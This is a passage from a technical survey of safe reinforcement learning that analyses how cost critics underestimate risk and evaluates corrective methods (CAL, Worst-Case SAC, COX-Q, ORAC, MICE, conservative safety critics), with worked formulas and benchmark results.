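Wu and colleagues answer the objection by arguing that the margin disappears as the critics learn. Their measurements support this near the final policy. The argument is less convincing for actions the policy has never tried, where the critics disagree strongly because data is scarce. As with other overestimated costs, the policy avoids those actions and so never gathers the data that would correct the estimate. A policy trained with CAL is most likely to expand its behaviour gradually, through actions similar to ones it already takes.

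### Critics that are wrong together

Pessimism can also be too weak. If all six critics underestimate a cost by 0.8, their standard deviation is the same as if they were all correct, so the margin doesn't increase to offset the error. With k = 0.5, the standard deviation would have to be 1.6 for the margin to cover it.

CAL's critics are likely to share errors because they differ only in their initial weights, and sparse costs can make this worse. Shared errors probably explain why the margin on PointButton2 was too small early in training, when the critics had learned least about danger.

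Training a policy against the critics' mean cost estimate plus a margin that grows with their disagreement steers it away from actions to which only one critic assigns a low cost, but not from actions that all the critics underestimate. Over time, the underestimates that remain at the policy's chosen actions should increasingly be ones that the critics share.

The margin can help even when the critics aren't independent, and the runs with k = 0 were clearly less safe. A higher k can partly compensate for correlated errors, but in the ten-action example, removing the bias would take a k of about 3.6 when the correlation is 0.75, compared with about 0.8 when the critics are independent. Training the critics on different batches, as Nagarajan and colleagues did with two reward critics, might reduce the correlation, but it would not help if the entire buffer lacked examples of a hazard.

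Li and colleagues kept CAL's augmented Lagrangian but replaced its ensemble bound with critics that predict the whole distribution of costs.

### The same bound on fixed datasets

On a fixed dataset, the margin may shrink as the critics fit the data, but it should remain large for actions the dataset doesn't cover. Good policies that rely on those actions are therefore permanently lost. The large margin is also useful, because the agent can't discover that an unfamiliar action is dangerous before deployment.

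Guo and colleagues use the same formula as CAL to compute the upper estimate that their algorithm compares with the cost budget. The margin makes it less likely that an underestimate will lead the algorithm to pursue the wrong objective.

The extra term in the cost critics' training loss compensates for the ensemble's main weakness by raising cost estimates even when all the critics agree. A third safeguard keeps the policy close to the behaviour in the dataset, where the critics should be more accurate.

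Guo and colleagues tested the algorithm on four speed-limited locomotion tasks with a cost limit of 10. They report cost as a multiple of the limit, so anything below 1 is safe. Their algorithm's cost was 0.89 on Ant, 0.00 on HalfCheetah, 0.79 on Hopper and 0.30 on Walker2d. It was the only one of seven methods to stay within the limit on all four. BCQ-Lag, which adds a Lagrange multiplier to an existing offline method, had costs of 8.40, 63.94, 14.92 and 0.07 on the same tasks.

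The algorithm of Guo and colleagues stayed safe while keeping most of the reward. On Ant, it earned a normalised reward of 0.88, compared with 0.99 for BCQ-Lag, which incurred more than nine times the cost. CPQ, an offline method that assigns high costs to actions outside the dataset, incurred no cost on Ant but had a reward of −1.01. On HalfCheetah, their algorithm earned 0.86 without using any of its cost budget. It may have been more cautious than necessary, since BCQ-Lag reached 1.06 by exceeding the cost limit.

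The ablations vary the cost limit and the strength of the pull towards the dataset's behaviour, but not the number of critics, the extra term in the critics' training, or k. The results therefore show that the three safeguards can work together on a fixed dataset, but not how much the ensemble contributes.

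## Experiments with critics that learn the whole cost distribution

Ensemble methods raise the cost estimate where their critics disagree. A distributional critic instead predicts how likely each total cost is, so the algorithm can judge an action by its bad outcomes rather than its average cost. Most of this work builds on Worst-Case SAC, which uses the conditional value at risk (CVaR), the average cost over the worst outcomes.

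### Judging an action by its worst outcomes

Yang and colleagues give a small example of why the mean can mislead. An agent takes two steps and can move or stay at each. Moving earns a reward of 1 and incurs a cost of 1, and the cost limit is 1.95. A policy that moves 90% of the time meets the limit with an average cost of 1.8, but it incurs a cost of 2 in 81% of episodes. The worst 10% of episodes all have a cost of 2, so applying the limit to their average would rule this policy out.

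Worst-Case SAC assumes that the discounted cost of an action follows a normal distribution. From the outputs of its mean and variance networks, it computes:

CVaR = mean + σ φ(Φ⁻¹(α)) / α

Here σ is the standard deviation, α is the fraction of worst outcomes (not SAC's entropy coefficient), and φ and Φ are the density and cumulative distribution of the standard normal. If the mean is 2.0, σ is 0.5 and α is 0.1, then φ(Φ⁻¹(α))/α is 1.755 and the CVaR is 2.0 + 0.5 × 1.755 = 2.88. The action's CVaR exceeds a discounted budget of 2.5, even though its mean is within it. When α = 1, the second term is zero and the algorithm reduces to SAC-Lag.

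The variance network learns from a bootstrapped target too:

variance target = (c + γQ_c′)² − Q_c² + γ²V′

Q_c′ and V′ are the predicted mean and variance at the next state. Averaged over the possible next states, the first two terms measure how much the expected cost varies with the next state. The last term accounts for the randomness in later costs.

Yang and colleagues trained each algorithm three times on a navigation task with a fixed hazard and goal and a limit of 15, then ran each final policy for 100 episodes:

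| Algorithm | Average cost | Average cost of the worst 10% | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 14.3 | 141.8 | 0.27 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.9 | 4.2 | 31.4 | 0.56 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.5 | 1.8 | 17.9 | 0.19 |
| Worst-Case SAC, α = 0.1 | 1.4 | 14.3 | −0.43 |

SAC-Lag kept its average cost within the limit, but 30 of its 300 episodes accounted for about 99% of its total cost. Only the strictest version of Worst-Case SAC kept the cost of the worst 10% of episodes under 15. Its average cost was less than a tenth of the allowed amount, and it earned less reward than the others. Because there were three training runs, one bad SAC-Lag run could have produced all 30 high-cost episodes. SAC-Lag also met its own constraint here, so the experiment tests protection against rare bad outcomes and provides little evidence about critics that underestimate cost.

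### When costs don't follow a bell curve

A normal distribution fits rare costs badly. Suppose an action's discounted cost is 0 with 95% probability and 20 otherwise. The cost then has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 4.4. The worst 5% of outcomes all cost 20, but the formula for a normal distribution gives an average of 10. For the worst half of outcomes, the formula overestimates the average, giving 4.5 instead of 2. Both errors occur even if the critic estimates the mean and standard deviation exactly.

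In a 2022 follow-up, Yang and colleagues replaced the two networks with a single implicit quantile network, which takes a probability τ as an extra input and returns the matching quantile of an action's cost. For τ = 0.9, for example, it returns the value that the cost should stay below nine times out of ten. To estimate the CVaR of the worst 10%, the algorithm draws several values of τ between 0.9 and 1 and averages the outputs.

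Training compares the τ-quantile for the current action with a target built from another randomly chosen quantile at the next state:

error = c + γ Z_τ′(s′, a′) − Z_τ(s, a)

Z_τ is the predicted quantile. The loss weights underestimates by τ and overestimates by 1 − τ. For the 90% quantile, an underestimate therefore counts nine times as much as an equal overestimate, which pushes the prediction up until about a tenth of the targets lie above it.

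Yang and colleagues compared the quantile and Gaussian versions on a toy problem in which a spy chooses how much risk to take on each mission. In one variant, the spy completes 100 missions and the total cost is close to normally distributed. Both versions stayed within the limit. In the other, spies who gather too little information retire after five missions, so the total costs form two separate clusters. The quantile version stayed within its limit at every worst fraction tested. The Gaussian version did so only for fractions of 0.7 and above, and became steadily less safe as the fraction shrank. Because the problem is so simple, the Gaussian's failure to match the two-cluster shape is a convincing explanation for the violations.

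### Random outcomes and wrong predictions

When the agent's predictions are accurate, CVaR protects against high costs that occur by chance, but learning a whole distribution does not stop the critic from underestimating costs. If the bootstrapped targets are too low, the whole learned distribution will be too low, including its worst tenth. The inequality that Gao and colleagues apply to the mean cost also holds for any other noisy estimate that a policy minimises, including CVaR.

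In the Gaussian version, an error in the mean can also shrink the safety margin. Suppose an action is equally likely to lead to a safe state with no future cost or a state beside a hazard with a future cost of 10. Ignoring the discount, the mean and standard deviation are both 5. If the critic estimates the second state's cost as 4, both drop to 2. The formula's CVaR for the worst 10% then falls from 13.8 to 5.5, well below the true value of 10. A quantile critic can also underestimate the CVaR. If the replay buffer contains no collisions on a dangerous short cut, the critic can learn that the cost there is always zero, and the CVaR is then zero whatever fraction of worst outcomes it covers.

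Using the CVaR raises the cost estimate, and the added margin may happen to cover the critic's error. In the first example the margin was 0.88, enough to absorb a uniform underestimate of 0.8. But the margin depends on how random the outcomes are, so an action with an almost certain outcome gets almost no margin, however badly the critic misjudges its cost.

The Safety Gym results in the 2022 paper look like a case of wrong predictions. Yang and colleagues trained each version with ten seeds and tested the final policies over 1,000 episodes, with a cost limit of 25. PointGoal and CarButton are two of the navigation tasks:

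| Critic and measure | PointGoal: cost; reward | CarButton: cost; reward |
|---|---|---|
| Gaussian, mean (SAC-Lag) | 40.4; 23.1 | 65.0; 11.5 |
| Gaussian, worst half | 37.2; 19.5 | 58.5; 7.1 |
| Quantiles, mean | 23.4; 15.5 | 24.0; 1.4 |
| Quantiles, worst half | 20.8; 9.2 | 16.0; 0.6 |

The Gaussian policies far exceeded the cost limit, yet their multipliers quickly settled at a small value. Yang and colleagues suggest that the algorithm "mistakenly takes the policy as safe" because the critic's estimate had converged below the limit. If costs are spread evenly over the episode, SAC-Lag's cost of 65.0 on CarButton is about 6.5 on the discounted scale, where the limit is 2.5. The critic's estimate would therefore have to be at least 4 too low on CarButton, and at least 1.5 too low on PointGoal by the same calculation. These figures are rough because the batch used to update the multiplier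 may not resemble the policy's own episodes, and the paper doesn't measure critic error directly.

The bell-curve assumption can't be the main cause of the violation. The average over the worst half of outcomes is never below the average over all of them, whatever the shape of the distribution. A policy with a mean cost of 37.2 therefore exceeds a limit of 25 on either measure, and a critic with the correct mean would have shown the violation.

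More surprisingly, the quantile version stayed within the cost limit even when it used only the mean. That setting gives no extra weight to bad outcomes, so the advantage must have come from how quantile training affected the cost estimate or learning in general. Yang and colleagues guess that quantile training improves exploration and prevents overfitting.

The loss function may also explain some of the quantile version's safety. To make training smoother, the algorithm uses the Huber loss, which squares errors smaller than 1. Yang and colleagues warn that this may bias the distribution, especially at high quantiles. A simple calculation, which is an illustration and not a published result, shows the direction of the bias in one case. If a one-step cost of 1 occurs 5% of the time, a critic that fits its loss perfectly overestimates the mean cost (0.12 instead of 0.05) and underestimates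 the worst 5% of outcomes (0.70 instead of 1). Overestimating the mean could make the policy safer by accident, which would also fit the low rewards in the table.

A later experiment with the same kind of critic went less well. McCarthy, Marinescu and colleagues (2025), in *Optimistic Exploration for Risk-Averse Constrained Reinforcement Learning*, ran the quantile version with a limit of 10 on the average cost of the worst half of episodes. Over five seeds, that average was 14.3 on PointGoal1 and 25.8 on PointButton1. On PointButton1, even the mean cost over all episodes, 14.8, was above the limit, which again suggests that the critic's whole predicted distribution was too low.

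McCarthy and colleagues blame the difficulty of optimising a CVaR computed from quantiles. They switched to an equivalent formula that finds a threshold b and adds the average excess above it, divided by the worst fraction:

CVaR = min over b of [b + E[max(0, C − b)] / α]

C is the discounted cost. For a fixed b, the objective is an ordinary average, which is easier to optimise. The cost in the worst half was then 9.0 on PointGoal1 and 13.0 on PointButton1. The critic still learned from its own targets, so part of the violation came from how the algorithm turned the distribution into a single number, and the rest of the violation remained.

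### Why rarer outcomes are harder to estimate

A smaller worst fraction gives a more cautious measure but a less reliable one. Keswani and colleagues prove a bound for SL-SAC, their quantile-based algorithm. Let δ be the root-mean-square error of the predicted quantiles, taken over the whole distribution, and let ε be the worst fraction, written α above. Then:

|true CVaR − estimated CVaR| ≤ δ / √ε

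The CVaR is the average of the top fraction ε of the quantiles. In the worst case, all of the critic's error is in those quantiles and has the same sign, so the possible error in the CVaR grows as ε shrinks. With δ = 0.5, the CVaR can be wrong by 0.5 when ε is 1, by 0.71 when ε is 0.5 and by 1.58 when ε is 0.1. For the worst 1% of outcomes, it can be wrong by 5, which is twice a discounted budget of 2.5.

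The bound limits the size of the error but not its direction, and a policy that minimises the estimate will favour actions whose CVaR is underestimated. In the earlier example of ten equally costly actions, CVaR errors with a standard deviation of 1.58 would make the lowest estimate 2.4 too low on average, which is almost the whole budget. This is an extreme case, but in general a smaller worst fraction makes the policy safer only if it raises the CVaR by more than it raises the selection bias.

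The theorem also suggests lowering the limit by δ/√ε as a remedy. Keswani and colleagues derive this tighter limit but don't use it, because nobody can compute δ without knowing the true distribution. They argue that δ was small anyway, since the critic's training loss fell quickly to a low value. This argument is weak because the loss compares the critic with targets made from its own predictions. If those targets are too low, a critic that matches them has a small loss but a large δ.

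SL-SAC is less exposed to this problem than Worst-Case SAC because it adjusts its multiplier using measured costs, although its actor still relies on the cost critic. The algorithm also adds noise when training its reward critics, which keeps them from converging on the same weights. Keswani and colleagues tried the same noise on the cost critic but left it out because costs fluctuated more and the estimates took longer to settle.

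The experiments with SL-SAC covered ten Safety-Gymnasium tasks, with five seeds, a cost limit of 25 and a worst fraction of 0.5. Its average cost was below the limit on all ten, and it had the lowest cost of six off-policy methods on seven, counting a tie at zero on HalfCheetah. On Ant its cost was 3.6 and its reward 3,104, compared with 13.7 and 1,707 for SAC-Lag. It did less well in navigation. On PointGoal1 its cost was 16.9 and its reward 11.0, compared with 20.0 and 15.0 for SAC-Lag, so its reward was about a quarter lower in exchange for a small gain in safety. On Hopper its average cost of 12.5 had a spread of 23.4 across seeds, so some runs probably exceeded the limit.

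SL-SAC was trained to limit the average cost of the worst half of episodes. The results table reports the average over all episodes, so it doesn't show whether SL-SAC met that constraint. An ablation varied the fraction of worst episodes from 0.2 to 1. Smaller fractions lowered the cost without much loss of reward. With a fraction of 1, which constrains the ordinary mean, the cost often hovered around the limit of 25 or exceeded it. A smaller fraction also makes the constraint stricter, because the same limit applies to a worse set of episodes, and the ablation can't separate that effect from any improvement in the critic.

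In MetaDrive, a driving simulator with random roads and traffic, Keswani and colleagues set a cost limit of 0.1 per episode, where each collision or departure from the road costs 1. SL-SAC settled at a lower cost than the other methods, but no method met the limit. They attribute this to unavoidable randomness in the traffic.

### Pooling quantiles and cutting the lowest

COX-Q, the algorithm of Li and colleagues, deliberately raises the whole predicted cost distribution. Each of its five cost critics predicts a set of quantiles. COX-Q pools all the quantiles, sorts them and discards the lowest ones before it forms the training target. For reward, it discards the highest. Suppose two cost critics predict the quantiles 0, 0, 1, 3 and 0, 1, 2, 5. The pooled average is 1.5, and discarding the two lowest values raises it to 2.0.

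Unlike CAL's margin, this cut changes the training targets, so its effect compounds. The effect can grow quickly when costs are sparse. In their navigation tasks, Li and colleagues use 32 quantiles per critic, for a pool of 160. If most of these are zero, discarding five zeros raises the average by 3.2%, while the discount factor of 0.975 lowers it by only 2.5%. The predicted cost of a distant hazard would then grow with every step back from it, as long as there were zeros left to discard.

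Li and colleagues used the cut only in the speed-limited locomotion tasks. They discarded no cost quantiles in simulated driving, or in navigation, where they found that discarding too many can hinder learning because rewards and costs are sparse. In navigation, they instead trained the actor and the multiplier on a CVaR-based estimate from the pooled quantiles, as Worst-Case SAC does. On the locomotion tasks, COX-Q soon reached test costs near zero with high rewards. Li and colleagues credit both the cut and off-policy learning, but none of their ablations removes the cut. The safety margin is also uncertain, because the paper gives the cost limit as 5 in the main text and 25 in an appendix.

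In the navigation experiments, COX-Q's cost critic underestimated costs at first, but its bias converged to zero on all five tasks. The baselines' estimates stayed unstable or too high. Li and colleagues conclude that pooling the quantiles makes the cost critic considerably more accurate.

That conclusion is plausible, since averaging over five critics reduces noise in the targets. But several of the baselines train on estimates that are meant to exceed the average cost. If the bias curves use those estimates, a positive bias is intentional. The paper says only that the curves come from the critics' outputs. Li and colleagues acknowledge that pooling has a drawback. Because all the critics learn from the same pooled targets, their estimates may agree even for actions the data hardly covers, which makes their disagreement a poor measure of their uncertainty.

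### Is exploration or underestimation the bottleneck?

COX-Q also uses its cost estimates to constrain exploration. When it collects data, it shifts the policy's average action a short way. If the estimated cost is within the limit, it shifts the action in the direction that raises an optimistic estimate of the reward fastest. If the estimated cost is over the limit, it adjusts that direction so that the optimistic reward estimate doesn't fall and an optimistic (low) estimate of the cost doesn't rise.

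It then limits the length of the shift so that the critics' average cost estimate stays within the budget. Suppose the budget is 1.0, the estimated cost is 0.7, and each unit of movement adds 0.1. The agent may then move 3 units. If the critics' estimate is 0.3 too low, the true cost is 1.0 before the move and 1.3 after it. Li and colleagues say that the method assumes accurate cost estimates and loses control of the cost when they are poor, particularly early in training. The algorithm partly guards against this by shortening the longest permitted shift when the measured cost of recent data is too high.

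To test how much exploration matters, Li and colleagues compared COX-Q with a version that had the same critics but no special exploration, and with another that explored without regard to the limit. On the locomotion tasks, both kinds of exploration raised the cost incurred during training, but COX-Q's limit kept it within budget. On the navigation tasks, all three versions performed almost alike. Li and colleagues conclude that when costs are sparse, the main bottleneck is underestimation rather than the exploration method.

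The evidence supports the second half of that conclusion better than the first. Changing the exploration made little difference, but no experiment tested whether removing the early underestimation would prevent the violations. The comparison also involved little exploration, because the navigation policies start out over the limit, which makes COX-Q shorten its shifts, and because reward and cost conflicted in fewer than 10% of the first 200,000 steps. Li and colleagues propose training more often on the informative transitions, which would test their diagnosis more directly.

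### Exploring with a deliberately low cost estimate

Underestimated costs aren't always harmful. McCarthy and colleagues designed ORAC (optimistic risk-averse actor-critic), an algorithm that deliberately lowers its cost estimates when exploring. The lower estimates are meant to stop the agent from avoiding a safe route because its cost was overestimated.

ORAC trains several quantile critics for cost. For each quantile, it takes the critics' average and subtracts a multiple of their standard deviation, then computes the CVaR from the lowered quantiles. This CVaR is lower than the critics' usual one but can still exceed the mean cost. If the critics' CVaR estimates average 2.9 and the subtraction lowers this by 0.4, the agent explores as though the CVaR were 2.5. ORAC also uses a raised estimate of reward, so the agent tries actions that might be both rewarding and safe. The low cost estimate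 only affects which actions the agent tries, and the policy and the multiplier still train on the usual CVaR.

McCarthy and colleagues tested this in a maze with two routes to the goal and a cost limit of 5. The long route always costs 4. The short route costs 2, or 20 if a guard is present, which happens in 15% of episodes in one setting and 10% in the other. Its average cost is therefore 4.7 in the first setting and 3.8 in the second. Both are under the limit, so an agent that constrains the mean cost should take the short route. An agent that constrains the cost of the worst 5% of episodes should take the long one, because those episodes all cost 20 on the short route.

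SAC-Lag always took the short route, as its constraint allows. Worst-Case SAC found the long route in six of ten runs with the more frequent guard and three of ten with the rarer one. In the other runs it typically got stuck and took neither route. ORAC found the long route in all ten runs with the more frequent guard and eight of ten with the rarer one. Overall, ORAC succeeded in 18 of 20 runs and Worst-Case SAC in 9, a large difference for an experiment of this size. McCarthy and colleagues think Worst-Case SAC overestimated the cost of the long route, but they don't report measuring this.

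ORAC's advantage over Worst-Case SAC was smaller on the standard benchmarks. These runs used ten seeds and limited the average cost of the worst half or the worst quarter of episodes to 10. With the worst half constrained, ORAC earned a reward of 34.2 on PointGoal1 and Worst-Case SAC earned 33.8, with almost identical costs. On PointButton1, ORAC kept the average cost of the worst half at 9.6, within the limit, while Worst-Case SAC reached 11.9. With the worst quarter constrained, both exceeded the limit on PointButton1, ORAC at 12.7 and Worst-Case SAC at 11.4. Most of these differences are well within the spread between runs.

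ORAC showed a clearer gain in CityLearn, a simulation of a building's energy supply with random power cuts. Its reward was about 8% better than Worst-Case SAC's (−1,299 against −1,418), and both kept the worst 5% of episodes under the cost limit of 720. SAC-Lag, which had no tail constraint, averaged 773. It also exceeded the mean cost limit of 10 in PointGoal1 and PointButton1, averaging 15.5 and 19.7.

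McCarthy and colleagues also varied how far ORAC lowers its cost estimates on PointButton1. Subtracting half a standard deviation gave a worst-half cost of 14.3, subtracting one gave 9.6, and subtracting one and a half gave 10.3. They suggest that enough optimism improves safety because it leads the agent to gather data where the critics are unsure. The evidence is weak because two of the settings had four seeds each and results varied widely between runs.

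Underestimating costs harms SAC-Lag, but this is compatible with ORAC's results because ORAC uses its low estimate only to collect data, which can then correct the critics. The agent still incurs real costs while collecting that data. McCarthy and colleagues state that their method does not guarantee safe exploration and aims for a policy that is safe after training. That may be a reasonable trade-off in a simulator, but much less so for a robot working near people.

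### The simulated driving trial

Li and colleagues compared the two approaches to exploration in SMARTS, a traffic simulator. The agent had to overtake a slow vehicle on a two-lane highway, or turn left at a junction without traffic lights and then change lanes. Colliding, leaving the road or driving on the wrong side incurred a cost of 10 and ended the episode. The limit on average cost per episode was 0.01, which a single collision in a thousand episodes would reach.

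ORAC's code wasn't available, and Li and colleagues couldn't find settings that made their own reimplementation stable on these tasks, so they combined ORAC's exploration with COX-Q's pooled quantile critics. After 512,000 training steps, they ran each policy 2,000 times in each scenario. The table gives collisions and then timeouts, which are runs where the vehicle failed to reach its goal within 60 seconds. The last column is the total number of collisions and departures from the road during training in all three scenarios.

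| Algorithm | Overtaking | Intersection | T-junction | Unsafe events in training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SAC-Lag | 194; 2 | 33; 0 | 55; 0 | 5,290 |
| CAL | 186; 1 | 23; 1 | 36; 17 | 3,958 |
| ORAC variant | 97; 887 | 18; 12 | 28; 86 | 10,641 |
| COX-Q | 99; 0 | 12; 0 | 21; 5 | 4,582 |

In the overtaking task, the ORAC variant had 97 collisions and COX-Q had 99. However, the ORAC variant also timed out in 887 runs, probably because it often stayed behind the slow vehicle, and 8.7% of its other 1,113 runs ended in a collision. COX-Q never timed out, and 5.0% of its runs ended in a collision. Counting only collisions would make an agent that often fails to overtake look as safe as one that overtakes.

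The ORAC variant also had more than twice as many unsafe events in training as COX-Q. The two share critics, so the likely cause is that the ORAC variant explores with a low cost estimate and no cap. CAL had the fewest unsafe events in training in every scenario, but it crashed more often than COX-Q in the tests.

COX-Q had about half as many collisions as SAC-Lag in the overtaking scenario and well under half as many in the other two. Its quantile critics may explain part of the difference, but COX-Q also differs from SAC-Lag in its exploration and its multiplier, and Li and colleagues report no measurements of critic error in the driving tasks.

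Each algorithm was trained only once per scenario, all with the same random seed, because training took so long. The 2,000 test runs therefore measure one trained policy precisely but give little evidence of how the algorithm would do if trained again. COX-Q and the ORAC variant differed by six or seven collisions at the two junctions, which is small enough to be chance even for these particular policies. The 887 timeouts are far too many to be explained by chance in testing, but a second training run might have produced an ORAC policy that overtakes.

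## Experiments that raise the cost critic's training target

A margin like CAL's raises the cost estimate that the actor and the multiplier use, but the critic still learns from the same targets and can stay as inaccurate as before. Some methods instead change the critic's training so that it predicts higher costs where an underestimate would be dangerous. Bootstrapping then carries the extra cost back to earlier states, so the policy can turn away before it gets close to the danger.

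Bootstrapping compounds extra cost just as it compounds errors. At a discount of 0.99, adding 0.01 to the cost at every state raises every estimate by 1.0, or 40% of a budget of 2.5. The effect therefore depends heavily on where an algorithm adds cost and what stops the addition from growing.

### A memory of unsafe states

Gao and colleagues built an algorithm called MICE (memory-driven intrinsic cost estimation), which extends either CPO or PID Lagrangian, the two on-policy methods whose critics they had found to underestimate cost. MICE stores states in which the previous round's policy incurred a cost, and adds cost to states that resemble them. It compresses each state with a random matrix that roughly preserves distances, which makes the states faster to compare.

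For every new state, MICE finds the ten nearest states in memory and computes an extra cost from their distances ℓ:

c_I = √(Σ ξ / (ℓ² + ξ)), with ξ = 0.001

If all ten stored states are identical to the new one, c_I is √10, or about 3.16. If all ten are at a distance of 0.1, it is 0.95, and at a distance of 1 it is 0.10. MICE normalises these values and adds them to the critic's target with a weight β:

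y_c = c + βc_I + γQ_c(s′, a′)

If a robot is beside a hazard but has not entered it, c is 0. With c_I = 0.5 and β = 0.2, the target rises by 0.1. Bootstrapping then raises the previous state's target by 0.099, on top of any extra cost added at that state.

Measured cost controls the weight. Let ε be the critic's estimate minus the discounted cost that the current policy actually incurs, α a step size and n the number of updates so far. The new weight is:

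β ← max(0, γⁿ(β − αε / c_I))

If the estimate is 1.7 and the measured cost is 2.5, then ε is −0.8. With α = 0.1 and the values above, the expression in brackets is 0.2 + 0.16 = 0.36, so an underestimate raises the weight and an overestimate would lower it. The factor γⁿ then shrinks the result regardless of the measured cost. The same calculation gives a new weight of 0.33 at the tenth update but 0.002 at the five-hundredth.

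MICE can't add cost near a hazard that the agent has never hit. For settings such as driving, where hitting one is too dangerous, Gao and colleagues suggest filling the memory from existing data. They also argue that the memory stops the agent from returning to dangers that its networks have forgotten. That can only work for recent dangers, since the memory holds unsafe states from the previous round and so loses any hazard that the policy avoids for one round.

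### Results with MICE

The main experiments covered four navigation tasks and four speed-limited locomotion tasks, with ten million steps per run, six random seeds and a cost limit of 25. MICE exceeded the limit much less than PID Lagrangian and CUP did, with similar or better reward. On the locomotion tasks, it stayed within the limit throughout training. It also matched the safety of two other baselines on those tasks, Sauté and Simmer, which are designed to avoid all violations, and did so with higher reward.

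The critic's estimates were clearly higher than those of the baselines, and the gap between estimated and measured cost approached zero. This is encouraging, but the check uses the same kind of measurement that adjusts β. The result shows that the feedback rule works on average over the policy's episodes, though not whether the memory adds cost in the states where the critic was wrong.

The critic alone cannot account for the safer behaviour, because MICE also adds βc_I to the advantage used to train the policy. The policy would therefore learn to avoid remembered hazards even if the critic were already accurate.

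In an appendix, Gao and colleagues compare MICE with the simpler, TD3-style remedy of taking the larger of two cost estimates, using PID Lagrangian with both on PointGoal1 and CarGoal1. Taking the larger estimate reduced the underestimation but didn't remove it. Gao and colleagues attribute this to the two networks remaining correlated, which agrees with the ten-action example, where correlated errors left much of the bias in place. MICE came closer to zero bias, broke the limit less and performed better.

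None of these experiments used an off-policy method. The same target would fit SAC-Lag with little change, but a SAC-Lag actor is trained directly on the critic's gradient and could find actions whose cost the critic underestimates. A memory of states doesn't distinguish these from other actions in the same state.

### Replacing the extra cost with a constant

To test whether MICE is just more cautious, Gao and colleagues replaced the memory-based cost with fixed constants of 3, 5 and 15. Reward fell, and a constant of 5 led to more violations than a constant of 3. They conclude that a larger addition to the cost estimate doesn't necessarily make the policy safer.

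Adding a constant K to every target would have little effect. Through bootstrapping, it eventually raises every estimate by K/(1 − γ), which is 100K at a discount of 0.99. The advantage is the cost of one step plus the discounted estimate for the next state, minus the estimate for the current state. Once the estimates have fully risen, the constant contributes K + 99K − 100K = 0 to the advantage, so it does not push the policy away from any particular action.

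Until then, the constant may do harm. The network has to raise its estimates by 300 for K = 3 and by 500 for K = 5, and a 1% error in either increase is larger than the discounted budget of 2.5. This could be why K = 5 did worse than K = 3, though the difference could also be noise between runs.

The ablation shows that it matters where the extra cost is added, but a constant is a weak baseline because it adds the same cost everywhere. A stronger baseline would multiply the real cost by 1.5 or lower the limit to 20. Either change would make the policy more cautious around actual hazards without any memory.

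### What the convergence theorem covers

Gao and colleagues prove that the MICE critic converges to the optimal cost function. The theorem assumes a finite number of states and actions, a lookup table with a separate estimate for each state-action pair, and infinitely many visits to every pair. An agent could meet the last condition only by repeatedly taking dangerous actions.

The proof requires the extra cost βc_I to fade to zero, which the factor γⁿ ensures. This leaves an ordinary cost critic, so the rest of the proof uses the standard convergence argument for value learning. The theorem therefore shows that the extra cost doesn't permanently distort the critic's estimates. It doesn't show that the extra cost removes underestimation, because under these assumptions the underestimation would disappear anyway.

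The most important assumption fails when the critic is a neural network. In a lookup table, updating one estimate leaves the others unchanged, and enough visits average out the noise. In a network, each update also shifts the estimates for similar states and actions, and a policy that keeps training can keep finding ones that are too low. The underestimation therefore need not fade as β does. If it persists, the decay in β that guarantees convergence also removes the protection against it.

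A separate theorem bounds the worst violation after a policy update:

new cost ≤ d − I + √(2φ) γ ε_A / (1 − γ)²

Here, I is the discounted total of the extra costs, φ limits how far the policy can move in one update, and ε_A is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy in any state. With the paper's settings of φ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, the last term is 1,400 times ε_A. If each step costs at most 1, the discounted cost cannot exceed 100, so the bound is uninformative once ε_A is above about 0.07. The bound is tighter than CPO's by I, which shrinks as β shrinks.

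### Conservative Q-learning with the sign reversed

Adding a penalty to the critic's loss can also raise its estimates. Conservative Q-learning (CQL) uses such a penalty for reward. According to *Deep Reinforcement Learning*, CQL lowers reward estimates for actions outside the dataset and keeps them high for recorded actions, which discourages the policy from choosing unfamiliar actions. For a cost critic, the signs have to be reversed so that the penalty raises cost estimates for actions outside the dataset.

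Bharadhwaj, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Conservative Safety Critics for Exploration*, made this reversal for agents that learn online. Their critic minimises:

½ E[(Q_c(s, a) − y_c)²] + α(E_D[Q_c(s, a)] − E_π[Q_c(s, a)])

E_D averages over stored actions, and E_π over actions the current policy would take in the same states. Minimising the loss raises the estimates for the policy's actions and lowers them for the stored ones. The weight α controls the strength of this effect.

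The effect is easiest to see in a lookup table. Setting the derivative to zero gives:

Q_c = y_c + α(π / π_D − 1)

Here π is how often the policy takes the action and π_D is how often the action appears in the data. Suppose the data contain a cautious action 90% of the time and a bold one 10% of the time, while the current policy takes each half the time. With α = 0.1, the bold action's estimate rises by 0.4 and the cautious action's falls by 0.04. If the policy matched the data, neither would change. The penalty is therefore strongest when the policy has moved away from the data. Wu and colleagues blame this mismatch for poor off-policy cost estimates.

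As a side effect, if a policy has stopped taking an action because it is dangerous, π is zero for that action and the penalty lowers its estimated cost by α. This drop is harmless when α is small, but it works against the penalty's purpose.

Small values are necessary anyway. The estimates in the example rise by 0.18 on average over the policy's choices. If the same mismatch occurs at every state, bootstrapping multiplies this by 100, to about 18, seven times the budget of 2.5. Experience with reward critics also supports small values. *Peng's Q(λ) for Conservative Value Estimation in Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) cites earlier findings that small changes in α can greatly affect CQL's performance, and notes that CQL can penalise rarely seen states too much.

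The squared error does not constrain the critic's estimate at actions that never appear in the data. *RankQ* (2026) points out that CQL's penalty is unbounded, so long training on a fixed dataset can make the critic's slopes very steep. With the penalty's sign reversed for a cost critic, the estimates would rise instead of fall. The actor's update multiplies the cost critic's slope by λ, so a steep slope could completely outweigh the reward.

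Bharadhwaj and colleagues tested their method, Conservative Safety Critics (CSC), on five simulated robot tasks, including driving through a maze with traps, pushing a block without toppling it and walking on four legs. The cost is 1 if the agent fails, which ends the episode, and 0 otherwise, so the critic estimates the probability of failure. With four seeds and a failure limit of 3%, CSC had up to 50% fewer failures than earlier safe exploration methods, with comparable or better reward. One baseline, which used an ensemble of safety critics, also got close to zero failures eventually, but much later in training than CSC.

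CSC also used its critic to reject risky actions before taking them, so the reduction isn't due to the loss alone. The main ablation varied the failure limit rather than α. Even with a limit of zero, the agent failed quite often at first, and the average dropped below the specified limits only after about 500 episodes. Bharadhwaj and colleagues attribute the early failures to a poorly trained critic. A penalty that only distinguishes the policy's actions from stored actions doesn't indicate which actions are dangerous, so the agent has to learn that from failures.

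### Why a fixed dataset is the hardest case

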